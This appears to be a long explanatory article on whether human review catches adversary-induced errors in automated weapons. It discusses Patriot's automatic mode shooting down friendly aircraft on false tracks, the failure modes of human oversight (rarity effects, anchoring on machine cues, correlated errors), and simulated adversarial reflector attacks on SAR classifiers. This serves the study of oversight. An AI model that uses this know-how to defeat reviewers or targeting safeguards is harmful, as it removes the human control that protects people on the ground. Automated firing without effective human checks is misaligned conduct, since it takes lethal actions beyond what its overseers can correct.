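# Whether human review catches the errors an enemy induces in automated weapons

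## What human review of automated weapons is meant to do

In human review of automated weapons, a person checks a machine's target identification before the weapon uses force, or just after. This reviewer may be a weapon operator, an intelligence analyst or a commander. Militaries arrange the review in one of two ways. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only if the reviewer authorizes the engagement, while a weapon with a human on the loop, which engineers also call supervisory control, fires unless the reviewer stops it.

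Two reasons to keep a human reviewer are legal accountability and protection against deception. An enemy can use an adversarial input, something placed in front of a sensor or in its data, to make the machine misidentify a target. Some analysts expect the reviewer to notice such inputs, because the tricks that fool machines seldom look convincing to people.

### The claim that people screen out adversarial inputs

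David Danks, then a professor of philosophy and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, set out this view in a 2020 IEEE Spectrum article, written for a project of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization. His examples come from research on self-driving cars and on classifiers, programs that sort images or other data into categories. Small, calculated changes to an image can make a classifier label a turtle a rifle, and a few pieces of tape can send a car into the wrong lane or past a stop sign at speed. A person looking at the same things still sees a turtle, or a stop sign with tape on it. Danks concludes that "human performance is strongly robust to adversarial attacks against AIs", and he recommends keeping people in or on the loop so that they can spot an attack and correct the system.

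The argument is strong. Danks points out that the conditions for these failures are unintuitive, so it is hard to predict when an attack will come or what the machine will do under it. Technical defences depend on anticipating something about the attack. Adversarial training, for example, trains the classifier on altered inputs, and probably helps most with the kinds of alteration the engineers included. A reviewer can look at the object and see that the label is absurd without knowing how the classifier works or that an attack is under way. And if human vision and the classifier fail on different inputs, an enemy who wants the weapon to hit the wrong target has to find something that fools both.

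Two years later, Alhajjar (2022) repeated the recommendation almost word for word in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited institute in Germany. Alhajjar, a researcher at the US Army Cyber Institute, dropped the hedge from Danks's statement that people can "(hopefully!)" recognize an attack. He also left out the limits that Danks spends much of his article discussing.

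Those limits concern intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which involve gathering and sifting sensor data before anyone considers firing. People can't go through all the data, so software filters it first, and a commander's understanding of the situation comes to depend on output that no one has checked. Some systems do part of the filtering on the sensor itself and may not keep the original image. Even if the image is kept, people may not have time to look at it. Danks is more worried about the corruption of commanders' beliefs than about direct attacks on a machine's decision-making.

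Neither author reports a test in which people reviewed a weapon's targets while someone tried to deceive it. The attacks in their examples were deliberate, but researchers devised them. The claim is therefore a plausible inference from how people see turtles and stop signs. Whether it applies to a weapon depends on whether the reviewer sees the target or only the label the system gives it, such as "rifle" for a turtle.

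### One engagement, step by step

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, is a useful example because it can run with a human either in or on the loop. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, describes its decision cycle in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

An engagement starts when the radar detects an object. The computer then opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, altitude and assigned identity. A track with no real object behind it is called a false track. Classification then determines what the object is, since Patriot has to tell apart the aircraft, cruise missiles and tactical ballistic missiles it covers. Identification determines whose the object is. One method is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft should answer.

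This is the first point where a person can change the outcome. Operators can question the identity on the screen and bring in information the radar lacks, such as word of a friendly flight due through the area. Someone then has to judge whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. Above the operators, a battalion headquarters coordinates several control stations, and an Air Force authority grants permission to engage.

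In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

The mode determines what happens when the reviewer does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot doesn't fire without the operator's approval, so a distracted or undecided operator won't shoot down a friendly aircraft but may let a real attack through. In automatic mode, the Patriot fires unless the operator stops it. An enemy trying to make a battery shoot down its own side's aircraft would therefore prefer it to be in automatic mode, while one trying to get a missile past it would prefer semi-automatic.

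Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic came from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system of the 1970s designed for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace, where classification and identification errors are much more likely. Hawley calls its algorithms brittle there, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they switched to it in 1991 to fight Iraqi Scud missiles, because engagements against ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for direct human participation.

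In both modes, the reviewer works from the computer's output. A Patriot operator sees a track on the console and cannot look at the aircraft itself to check whether the track is wrong.

Review at the authorization step also misses some errors. Alhajjar imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones, and a classifier that mistakes an enemy fighter jet for a bird. If the weapon needs approval to fire, a reviewer can stop it from attacking the friendly vehicles. But the reviewer never sees the jet, because the system doesn't request approval to fire at something it has classified as a bird.

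Patriot can carry out an engagement by itself. Decision-support systems only sort intelligence and nominate targets, and people decide whether to strike those targets with some other weapon. A Pentagon official relied on this distinction in June 2026, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The official said that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A strike on a target nominated by such a system needs a human decision, but that requirement alone does not show how good the decision is. A reviewer who knows about a target only what the nominating software has supplied is in much the same position as the operator at the Patriot console, even with more time to think.

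### Accidents and enemy deception

Automated weapons can misidentify targets even when no enemy is trying to deceive them. In 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and Hawley reports that in the F-18 case radar interference had produced a false missile track. That interference was accidental, but an enemy could try to cause the same error by spoofing, or sending false signals that a sensor accepts as real.

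An accidental error and one induced by an enemy might look identical on the screen, but the crew would be less likely to catch the induced one because the enemy can choose its timing. A deception can arrive in the middle of a large raid, or while friendly aircraft are returning to base, when the crew has the least attention to spare.

An enemy can also reuse a successful deception. Weapons of one type tend to run the same software, so an input that fools one battery may fool the next until someone diagnoses and corrects the fault. The attacker can develop the deception on a stand-in, without a captured copy of the weapon. Alhajjar explains that an input built to confuse one model can have a similar effect on a different one, a property researchers call transferability. Engineers usually judge a weapon by counting its wrong identifications in trials and expecting a similar rate in similar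 conditions. That estimate is unreliable under attack, because the rate then depends on how hard and how well the enemy tries.

An enemy can target the human reviewer as well as the machine. A crew may learn to ignore warnings after false alarms. Jamming may cut the voice link that would have carried a correction. A decoy's shape and flight path can seem plausible to a person who expects an attack.

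Danks thinks adversarial attacks are a real concern for automated weapons, even though they need careful construction and are unlikely to be common in everyday life. Militaries most want to send machines into places that the enemy controls or contests, where the enemy has the time and ability to prepare and the most control over what the sensors detect.

Evidence from accidents therefore needs careful handling, and it makes up most of the public record of automated weapons hitting the wrong target. Crews that miss accidental errors seem likely to miss plausible deceptions more often. They may catch errors caused by adversarial images more often, since a turtle labeled "rifle" is a far stranger mistake than a friendly jet labeled "missile", and strange mistakes ought to be easier to catch. Danks's claim relies on that strangeness, so it is weakest where the reviewer cannot see the object or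 the enemy has taken care to make the error look ordinary.

### What US policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). That phrase does not by itself require a person to approve each engagement, and it does not specify what the person exercising judgment must know.

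The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The update left the core of the directive unchanged, according to the department's own report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered another revision within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The phrase about human judgment quoted above comes from the 2023 text.

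Other documents suggest that policy is moving toward less human review. NDTV reports that US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it, describes current practice as "human in the loop" but also refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced negotiators at the United Nations to drop a requirement for human review of AI-selected targets from a draft framework on lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

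### What a reviewer needs in order to stop an error

None of these rules guarantees that a reviewer will catch errors. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). To stop an error, a reviewer needs independent evidence, time, attention and authority. Review is nominal when the person who formally approves lacks the evidence, time or authority to find and stop a mistake.

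Independent evidence is information about the target that the enemy's deception of the machine has not corrupted. If an enemy has spoofed the radar, studying the radar display more closely will not help, because it shows the same false track. A different kind of sensor might help, or a call from a pilot who can see the object. In the turtle example, the person already has independent evidence because they see the animal directly.

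The time available for review runs from when contrary evidence reaches the reviewer to the last moment when a halt or an abort still works. In that time, the reviewer must notice the evidence, make sense of it and get an order through. For a ballistic missile, there may be almost no time.

Attention means the reviewer looks at the contrary evidence while it can still affect the decision and treats it as a reason for doubt. Monitoring a machine that is usually right is a different job from operating a weapon by hand. Hawley writes that the Army had trusted Patriot naively and had not adequately prepared its crews to monitor it. He was explaining accidents in which no enemy was trying to distract the crews.

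Authority is the power to stop the engagement and the practical freedom to use that power. On Patriot, the operator who doubts a track and the officer who can call off the shot can be in different places. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A commander with a working abort switch could meet that definition but have no reason to press it because the display is full of false tracks.

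## How to calculate what review catches

How many wrong identifications get past review depends on how often the machine errs and on how often the reviewer misses one of its errors. The two rates multiply:

$$P(\text{error gets through}) = P(\text{machine errs}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses it} \mid \text{machine errs})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term applies only to cases in which the machine has erred. That term equals one minus the catch rate, the share of the machine's wrong identifications that the reviewer stops. The formula leaves out identifications that never reach a reviewer, such as the enemy jet classified as a bird.

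Trials can provide the machine's error rate, at least for conditions like those of the trial. The catch rate is harder to get, and the reviewer's general accuracy is a poor substitute for it.

### Why general accuracy is the wrong number

Suppose the machine errs on 5% of cases and the reviewer, working alone, errs on 10%. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses 10% of the machine's errors, and 5% × 10% = 0.5% of all cases are errors that get through. If the reviewer instead misses 70% of the machine's errors, 3.5% of all cases are errors that get through, seven times as many.

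A reviewer's overall error rate doesn't determine how many of the machine's errors the reviewer misses. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the reviewer makes 100 errors and the machine makes 50. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses about 5 of the machine's errors. With a 70% miss rate, the reviewer misses 35 of them, yet the overall error rate is still 10%. That rate is also compatible with missing all 50 or none.

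Errors are correlated when the same conditions, such as haze or good camouflage, mislead both the person and the machine. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), a paper on human-AI teams, treats independence as plausible for easy cases, where people make few mistakes and make them at random. It warns that one error rate can depend heavily on the other when people and models share systematic weaknesses. A carefully prepared enemy deception is unlikely to be an easy case.

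Danks's argument that people will spot adversarial inputs implies that this correlation is low. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) gives some support for this from outside weapons. It compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic legal evidence, using 999 images. The correlation between people being right and any one model being right was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between the models. A person should therefore add more to a model's judgement than another model would.

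But even a weak correlation does a lot of damage when errors are rare. For a machine with error rate $p$ and a reviewer with error rate $q$, a correlation of $r$ gives

$$P(\text{both err}) = pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

For illustration, assume the machine errs on 5% of cases, the reviewer errs on 10%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both then err on about 2.5% of cases, so the reviewer misses about half of the machine's errors. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would miss only one in ten. Nobody has shown that 0.3 is the right figure for a weapon's reviewer, and it could change with a different sensor or enemy.

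The review procedure can also make the reviewer's errors correlate with the machine's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, argues that people and machines tend to fail differently because they learn differently. But it says that this independence should be measured for each particular person and machine, and warns that a badly organized review easily destroys it.

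Showing reviewers the machine's answer may be enough to make them miss errors they would otherwise catch. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants classified samples of dark and light cells, some of them with advice from a simulated AI system. The experimenters deliberately made the advice wrong for one kind of sample, so the errors were neither accidents nor attacks. On those samples, participants without advice erred 4% of the time in the first phase of the experiment, while the two groups with advice erred 32% and 35% of the time. These results show that a person's unaided accuracy can be a poor guide to what they will catch in review, even when it is measured on exactly the cases the machine gets wrong.

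Testers have to measure the catch rate on known machine errors, with reviewers seeing the machine's answer on the screen as they would in service. A good machine makes few such errors. If it errs on 1% of nominations, testers need about 5,000 nominations to collect 50 errors, and a catch rate of 80% measured on 50 errors is uncertain by roughly 11 percentage points either way. Testers can plant errors to get a larger sample, but then the result depends on how closely the planted errors resemble those an enemy would cause.

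### What an enemy does to the catch rate

In another invented case, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. Review stops 80% of the wrong ones, so 10 pass. An enemy then adds 100 false targets, which the software also nominates. These look plausible enough that review stops only 30% of them, so 70 pass. With the original 10, reviewers now approve 80 wrong targets, eight times as many as before.

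The machine's error rate has risen less than threefold, from 5% to 13.6% (150 of 1,100 nominations). A commander who knew the new error rate but still assumed an 80% catch rate would expect 30 wrong targets to pass. The true catch rate across all errors is now 47%, although the reviewer still catches ordinary errors at the same rate as before.

A catch rate measured on accidental errors can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how many errors review will catch in an attack. An enemy can test decoys on its own people before using them and keep the ones that fool both a classifier and a human observer, which selects for correlated errors.

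### Sensitivity and threshold

None of these calculations counts the correct targets that review rejects, so a reviewer who approved nothing would catch every error. Psychologists describe the tradeoff between stopping errors and approving correct targets with signal detection theory, a model of how people tell a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

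For a reviewer, the signal is an error by the machine. Every nomination raises some amount of doubt, and wrong ones raise more on average, but some correct identifications look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The model separates two things:

- Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer can tell wrong identifications from correct ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance between the averages of the two bell curves, in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer cannot tell them apart at all.
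- The decision threshold, or criterion, is how much doubt the reviewer requires before rejecting a target. A lower threshold stops more errors and also produces more false vetoes, which are rejections of correct identifications.

Sensitivity follows from two rates that testers can count. In the notation of *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), it is

$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

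where Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. In review, the hit rate is the catch rate and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct targets that the reviewer vetoes.

The table applies an invented sensitivity of 2 to the 1,000 nominations above, before the enemy adds anything. Only the threshold changes from row to row.

| Catch rate | Wrong targets stopped (of 50) | Correct targets vetoed (of 950) | Decisions that are right |
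|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (approves everything) | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 50% | 25 | 22 | 95% |
| 80% | 40 | 117 | 87% |
| 90% | 45 | 224 | 77% |

When the machine is usually right, a reviewer who approves everything can be right more often than one who stops 80% of the errors, so accuracy is a bad way to grade reviewers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes studies of AI assistance that report accuracy or how often people agree with the AI, because these measures don't show whether the system's design has shifted people's thresholds.

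Reviewers miss most of the enemy's 100 false targets because they have trouble telling them from correct ones. If reviewers keep the threshold that stopped 80% of ordinary errors, a catch rate of 30% on the false targets implies a sensitivity to them of only about 0.6. Lowering the threshold enough to stop 80 of the 100 would also veto about 550 of the 950 correct targets. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious only lowers their threshold, and they need independent evidence to raise their sensitivity.

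### Why a peacetime threshold can be wrong in war

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. In the standard form of the theory, a reviewer should veto a target when

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{machine wrong})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{machine right})} > \frac{P(\text{machine right})}{P(\text{machine wrong})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false veto}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}$$

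Suppose that vetoing a correct nomination is as bad as approving a wrong one. With 950 correct nominations and 50 wrong ones, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer should veto only on evidence at least 19 times as likely under an error as under a correct identification. Once the enemy adds its 100 false targets, the figure drops to about 6. Evidence ten times as likely under an error therefore justifies a veto only after the deception begins.

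War also changes how much harm a false veto does. Rejecting a real missile track in peacetime is unlikely to hurt anyone, because there are hardly any real missiles to reject. During an attack, it may lead to the deaths of people the battery protects. If a false veto became three times as harmful in the example, the two changes would cancel out and the threshold would return to 19. Whether a crew should become more or less willing to veto therefore depends on the war, including the mix of objects in the sky. Over Iraq in 2003, for example, friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles.

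Reviewers also have good reason to lean towards a reliable machine. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person with an alerting system does best with two thresholds for accepting a signal, a lower one when the system has flagged a signal and a higher one when it has not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that a general tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. Deception can make a normally more accurate AI less accurate than the reviewer, but only on the targets involved in the deception, and the reviewer is not alerted to the change.

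Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply this kind of analysis to autonomous weapons. They use information theory to estimate how much of the outcome a person determines, and find that the human share is often low even when the person has major functions. For that reason, they call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading. Their model assumes that the probabilities stay constant and that the characteristics of the person and the machine are known. An enemy that changes its methods breaks both assumptions, so the model may well overstate what a reviewer contributes under attack.

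### How rarity makes errors easier to miss

People learn thresholds like these from experience rather than by calculation, and someone who reviews a good machine has seen very few errors. Experiments on visual search suggest how much that matters, though the researchers planted the targets, so the misses came from neither accidents with weapons nor enemy deception.

The best-known experiment is in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Twelve observers looked for tools in cluttered images of overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The last condition took 2,000 trials to present 20 tools.

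Other researchers have found the same pattern in many tasks. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, found it with road hazards shown briefly in changing scenes, a task somewhat closer to watching a live display than searching a still picture is. The effect is worse for very rare items. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection in a baggage-screening game fell with the logarithm of how often an item appeared. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

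Training does not reliably remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that professional screeners also miss rare targets. The screeners went through five sets of bags, and threats were common only in the fourth (Hopkin, *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*). Detection improved in the fourth set and stayed better in the fifth, when threats were rare again.

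The evidence from medicine is mixed. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe recounts how he and his collaborators slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a Boston hospital, one or two cases a week. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions among either radiologists or novices. A 2003 radiology study by Gur and colleagues also found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy.

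One explanation for such differences is speed. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the tool search with 20 young adults and simpler images, in which the objects did not overlap. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without the key missed 10% of tools when tools were common and 31% when they appeared in 2% of images. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many people had seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff note that their participants answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

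This suggests that a working abort command on a weapon could correct some of the errors that a hurried reviewer approves, but it would not help with errors the reviewer never noticed. Slowing people down may not be enough either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a forced delay before answering did not eliminate the effect.

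Researchers mostly attribute the extra misses to the threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that rarity makes people less willing to answer "present" and has less effect on their ability to tell targets from other objects. Feedback appears to matter too, because in several studies the paper reviews, the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. In one of those studies, people matched unfamiliar faces, a task that is more like checking an identification than searching a suitcase is. A crew on a simulator may get such feedback constantly, while an analyst who approves a strike may never learn what was at the target, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be for any particular reviewer.

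Even when the effect is at full strength, a more accurate machine still leaves fewer errors after review. As an illustration, suppose a reviewer had the miss rates from the 2005 experiment. If the machine erred on 10% of cases, errors would get past review in 1.6% of cases. If it erred on 1%, they would get past in 0.3%. The machine would make a tenth as many errors, but the number getting past review would fall only to about a fifth.

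An attack changes the machine's error rate faster than the reviewer's expectations adjust. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that errors can come from a mismatch between how often people expect a hazard and how often it occurs. A reviewer who has spent months approving correct nominations has this mismatch when a deception campaign begins, because they still expect errors to be rare.

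Reviewers can also come to expect too many errors. In a simulated baggage search, false alarms rose when targets appeared in 98% of trials, according to an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). If the same happens in review, an enemy could send so many obvious false tracks that the crew starts vetoing by habit, and then launch a real missile.

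## Sensor data that people cannot read directly

Anyone who looks at the turtle in Danks's example can tell that it isn't a rifle, but people who review military targets often can't see the object itself. A radar, a thermal camera or a satellite-navigation receiver gives them a symbol, a processed picture or a pair of coordinates that software has produced from measurements they never see. If an enemy has corrupted those measurements, the reviewer is checking the machine's answer against the same corrupted data that produced it.

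### Radar tracks and IFF replies

An air-defence radar measures only a few things about an object. The delay between a pulse and its echo gives the distance, the direction of the beam gives the bearing and elevation, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed towards or away from the radar. Software discards echoes too weak to distinguish from noise, and many echoes from hills, buildings and rain. It links the remaining detections from one sweep to the next, predicts the object's position during short gaps, and shows the operator a symbol with a speed, an altitude and an identity.

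By then the individual echoes have usually gone from the display, and a track based on a few doubtful detections can look as reliable as one based on hundreds of good ones. The operator can still check whether the track behaves like the object it is labelled as. For example, a track labelled as an airliner is suspicious if it doubles its speed within seconds. But a false track with a believable speed, height and route passes this check, whether it was created by an enemy or by interference, as with the false missile track that led to the loss of an F-18 in 2003.

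IFF gives operators a second signal, but they still cannot see the aircraft. Military modes encrypt the exchange, so a valid reply is strong evidence of a friendly transponder. Civil modes are not encrypted, and a civil code shows only what some transmitter sent. A missing reply is much harder to interpret, because the console may show the same blank for a hostile aircraft as for a friendly one whose transponder has failed or has the wrong code loaded.

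Suppose that 990 of 1,000 aircraft are friendly and that 2% of the friendly ones fail to reply. About 20 friendly aircraft and all 10 hostile ones are silent, so two-thirds of the silent aircraft are friendly. If jamming raises the failure rate to 20%, about 95% of the silent aircraft are friendly. A silent aircraft looks the same on the operator's display in both cases, but under jamming a missing reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

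### How synthetic aperture radar forms a picture

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images look like photographs, which makes them easy to misread. SAR works at night and through cloud and smoke. One company, ICEYE, was operating 48 SAR satellites in June 2025, according to *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a paper on deceiving the classifiers that sort SAR images.

An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it flies and records the echoes at many points along its path. A processor then combines the echoes as though one enormous antenna had received them. The longer the stretch of path, the finer the detail:

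$$\delta \approx \frac{\lambda R}{2L}$$

Here δ is the smallest distance along the flight path at which the radar can separate two objects, λ is the wavelength, R is the distance to the scene, and L is the length of path over which the radar collects echoes. With a 3-centimetre wavelength and a scene 50 kilometres away, the radar must collect echoes over about 750 metres of flight to reach a resolution of 1 metre.

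A radar image differs from a photograph in several ways. The radar sorts echoes by distance, so a tower whose top is nearer to the radar than its base seems to lean towards the radar, an effect called layover. Radar shadow, which has nothing to do with the sun, is the dark area behind an object where the pulses did not reach. The image holds no information about anything in that area. Speckle is a grain of bright and dark dots that appears even on a uniform field, because echoes from many small features within one pixel strengthen or cancel each other. Software that smooths speckle away can also remove small details. *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2008) adds that distances between objects can be distorted and that an object's apparent size may not match its true size.

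The ordinary display also leaves out phase, the fine timing of the radio wave. The processor needed phase to build the image, but the analyst sees only the strength of the combined echo at each point.

Targets can be very small in these pictures. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), observers searched US Air Force radar images for a Scud missile launcher. The launcher was 43.5 feet long and the resolution was about 4 feet, so it covered roughly ten pixels. The researchers clipped and rescaled the brightness of each image before showing it. They told the observers to look for three bright returns close together and pick out the launcher by its length.

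An analyst has little information to work with but can check the size, spacing and setting of the bright spots. The analyst would reject a false target in the middle of a lake but could accept one of about the right length in a plausible place for a launcher.

### What trained analysts can tell from radar images

Experience helps people read SAR, but it doesn't make them reliable. In *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories showed 20 pairs of radar images to eight professional analysts, eight people who worked with SAR in other jobs, and eight novices. Half of the pairs contained a target of the kind the analysts looked for at work, and nobody was trying to deceive the participants. The analysts were right 74.4% of the time, the experienced non-analysts 70.0% and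 the novices 56.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The analysts were faster than the experienced non-analysts, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The 2008 experiment by Setter and colleagues comes closer to weapon review, because the participants checked a machine's designations. The researchers placed radar images of tanks, armoured vehicles, trucks and bulldozers into 72 scenes and drew red ellipses around some of them to imitate an automatic target recognizer. One ellipse in five surrounded a truck or a bulldozer, which did not count as a target. Twenty-five people with a background in military SAR analysis took part, but the researchers excluded five whose knowledge of SAR targets was very superficial.

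The other 20 analysts vetoed about 60% of the false designations and 16% of the correct ones. Their review cut the share of wrong vehicles from 20% of all designations to about 11% of the accepted ones. By the formula in the previous section, these figures imply a sensitivity of about 1.25. At that sensitivity, stopping 80% of the false designations would have required rejecting about a third of the correct ones.

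These errors were planted but not designed to fool anyone. They were also common, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The analysts could take as long as they liked, but they spent about four seconds on each vehicle. When the researchers tracked the eyes of nine analysts in a shorter version of the study, the analysts never looked at about 6% of the vehicles.

An aid meant to help analysts check the recognizer's designations made no measurable difference. In half of the trials, analysts could open a window with a photograph, a sample radar image and sketches of a vehicle for comparison. If they clicked on a truck that the recognizer had wrongly designated as a target, the window repeated the error by opening on one of the three real target types, and they had to scroll to find the truck.

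In an earlier experiment, *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert SAR analysts from the Israeli Air Force with and without the recognizer's designations. They told the analysts how reliable the recognizer was. When told that 80% of its designations were correct, the analysts marked 71% of the real targets and 27% of the non-targets, compared with 58% and 18% on matched images with no designations. When told that only 33% were correct, they marked fewer of both than they did unaided. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably, so the stated reliability had mainly changed how readily they marked something as a target.

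Setter and colleagues see this as potentially useful, and recommend giving analysts valid figures for the machine's reliability. That is good advice as long as the figures are accurate. An enemy who deceives the recognizer makes them wrong, and an analyst who still believes the 80% figure will accept too many of its identifications.

Bad cues can also lead people away from targets they might have found alone. In the 1997 Scud experiment, 12 volunteers with no operational radar experience located the launcher in 79% of images, with or without cue boxes from real detection software, though the boxes made them slightly more confident. When boxes marked the launcher and both vehicles near it, they found it 88% of the time, but when all four boxes marked the wrong things, they found it only 71% of the time. The images may explain part of that drop, since scenes that are harder for software may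 be harder for people too. The volunteers were also slower and less confident on those images, so the bad cues did not fool them completely. The software made these mistakes without any enemy interference.

### Adversarial inputs to radar-image classifiers

Researchers have shown that attacks can fool classifiers of radar images, but so far mostly in computer experiments. Lemeire and colleagues simulated radar reflectors on and around a military vehicle and calculated how the classifier's answer would change. With four reflectors in calculated positions, the classifier misidentified the vehicle 69.1% of the time on average, even though the simulated attacker did not know the radar's viewing angle. With random positions, the rate was 7.4%, so the presence of reflectors alone does not explain the effect. When the attacker knew the viewing angle, the rate rose as high as 99.2%, but the researchers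 measured this on the same image they had used to work out the attack.

The simulation has limited physical realism. It leaves out radar shadows and some of the reflections between the vehicle and the added objects, and it assumes exact placement. If the vehicle moves, somebody has to set everything up again. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system. Since then, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, have proposed an attack that resembles electronic jamming and claimed "strong potential for physical realization", which falls short of a demonstration.

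It is also unclear how visible the changes have to be. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, describe classifiers as highly vulnerable to almost imperceptible changes, but *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that SAR images contain so little information that an effective attack often needs more perceptible changes than it would in a photograph. Lemeire and colleagues point out that attackers have less need for subtlety because people find SAR hard to interpret. An analyst may see an extra bright spot and have no reason to think it odd.

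No published experiment seems to have settled this by showing attacked radar images to trained analysts. The success rates above count only the classifier's mistakes. Such a test looks feasible, because Lemeire's paper credits MSTAR, the collection of military vehicle images that Setter's team used to build the scenes for its analysts.

### Thermal images

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects give off, which depends mainly on their temperature and surface. Software adjusts the contrast to suit the scene, so the picture shows which parts are warmer than others but usually not how warm they are. It doesn't show colour or most painted markings. A reviewer sees a vehicle as a grey shape with bright patches over the engine, the exhaust and the running gear, and those patches change as the engine cools or the sun warms the hull.

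A thermal image shows the object much more directly than a radar track does. A person can often tell that a vehicle is there, and sometimes that it is a tank. Telling whose tank it is takes finer detail, which may be missing at long range or from a poor angle. An object with roughly the right outline and warm spots in the right places could therefore get past a reviewer.

The military record on this problem concerns accidents. Dyer and O'Kane, in *CVIPlus*, attribute the night-time friendly-fire incidents of the 1991 Gulf War partly to inadequate training in how vehicles look through thermal sights. The US Army had fielded such sights for anti-armour weapons since the 1970s. People were looking at the thermal image themselves in those incidents, so being able to see it did not prevent the errors.

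See and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Adams in which people identified seven types of ship in infrared images, with and without a machine's suggestion. The suggestion improved their accuracy most when the machine was highly accurate and the image was badly distorted. Relying on a good machine in this way is sensible, but it suggests that people rely on the machine most when they are least able to check its answer against the image.

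### Positions that someone else reports

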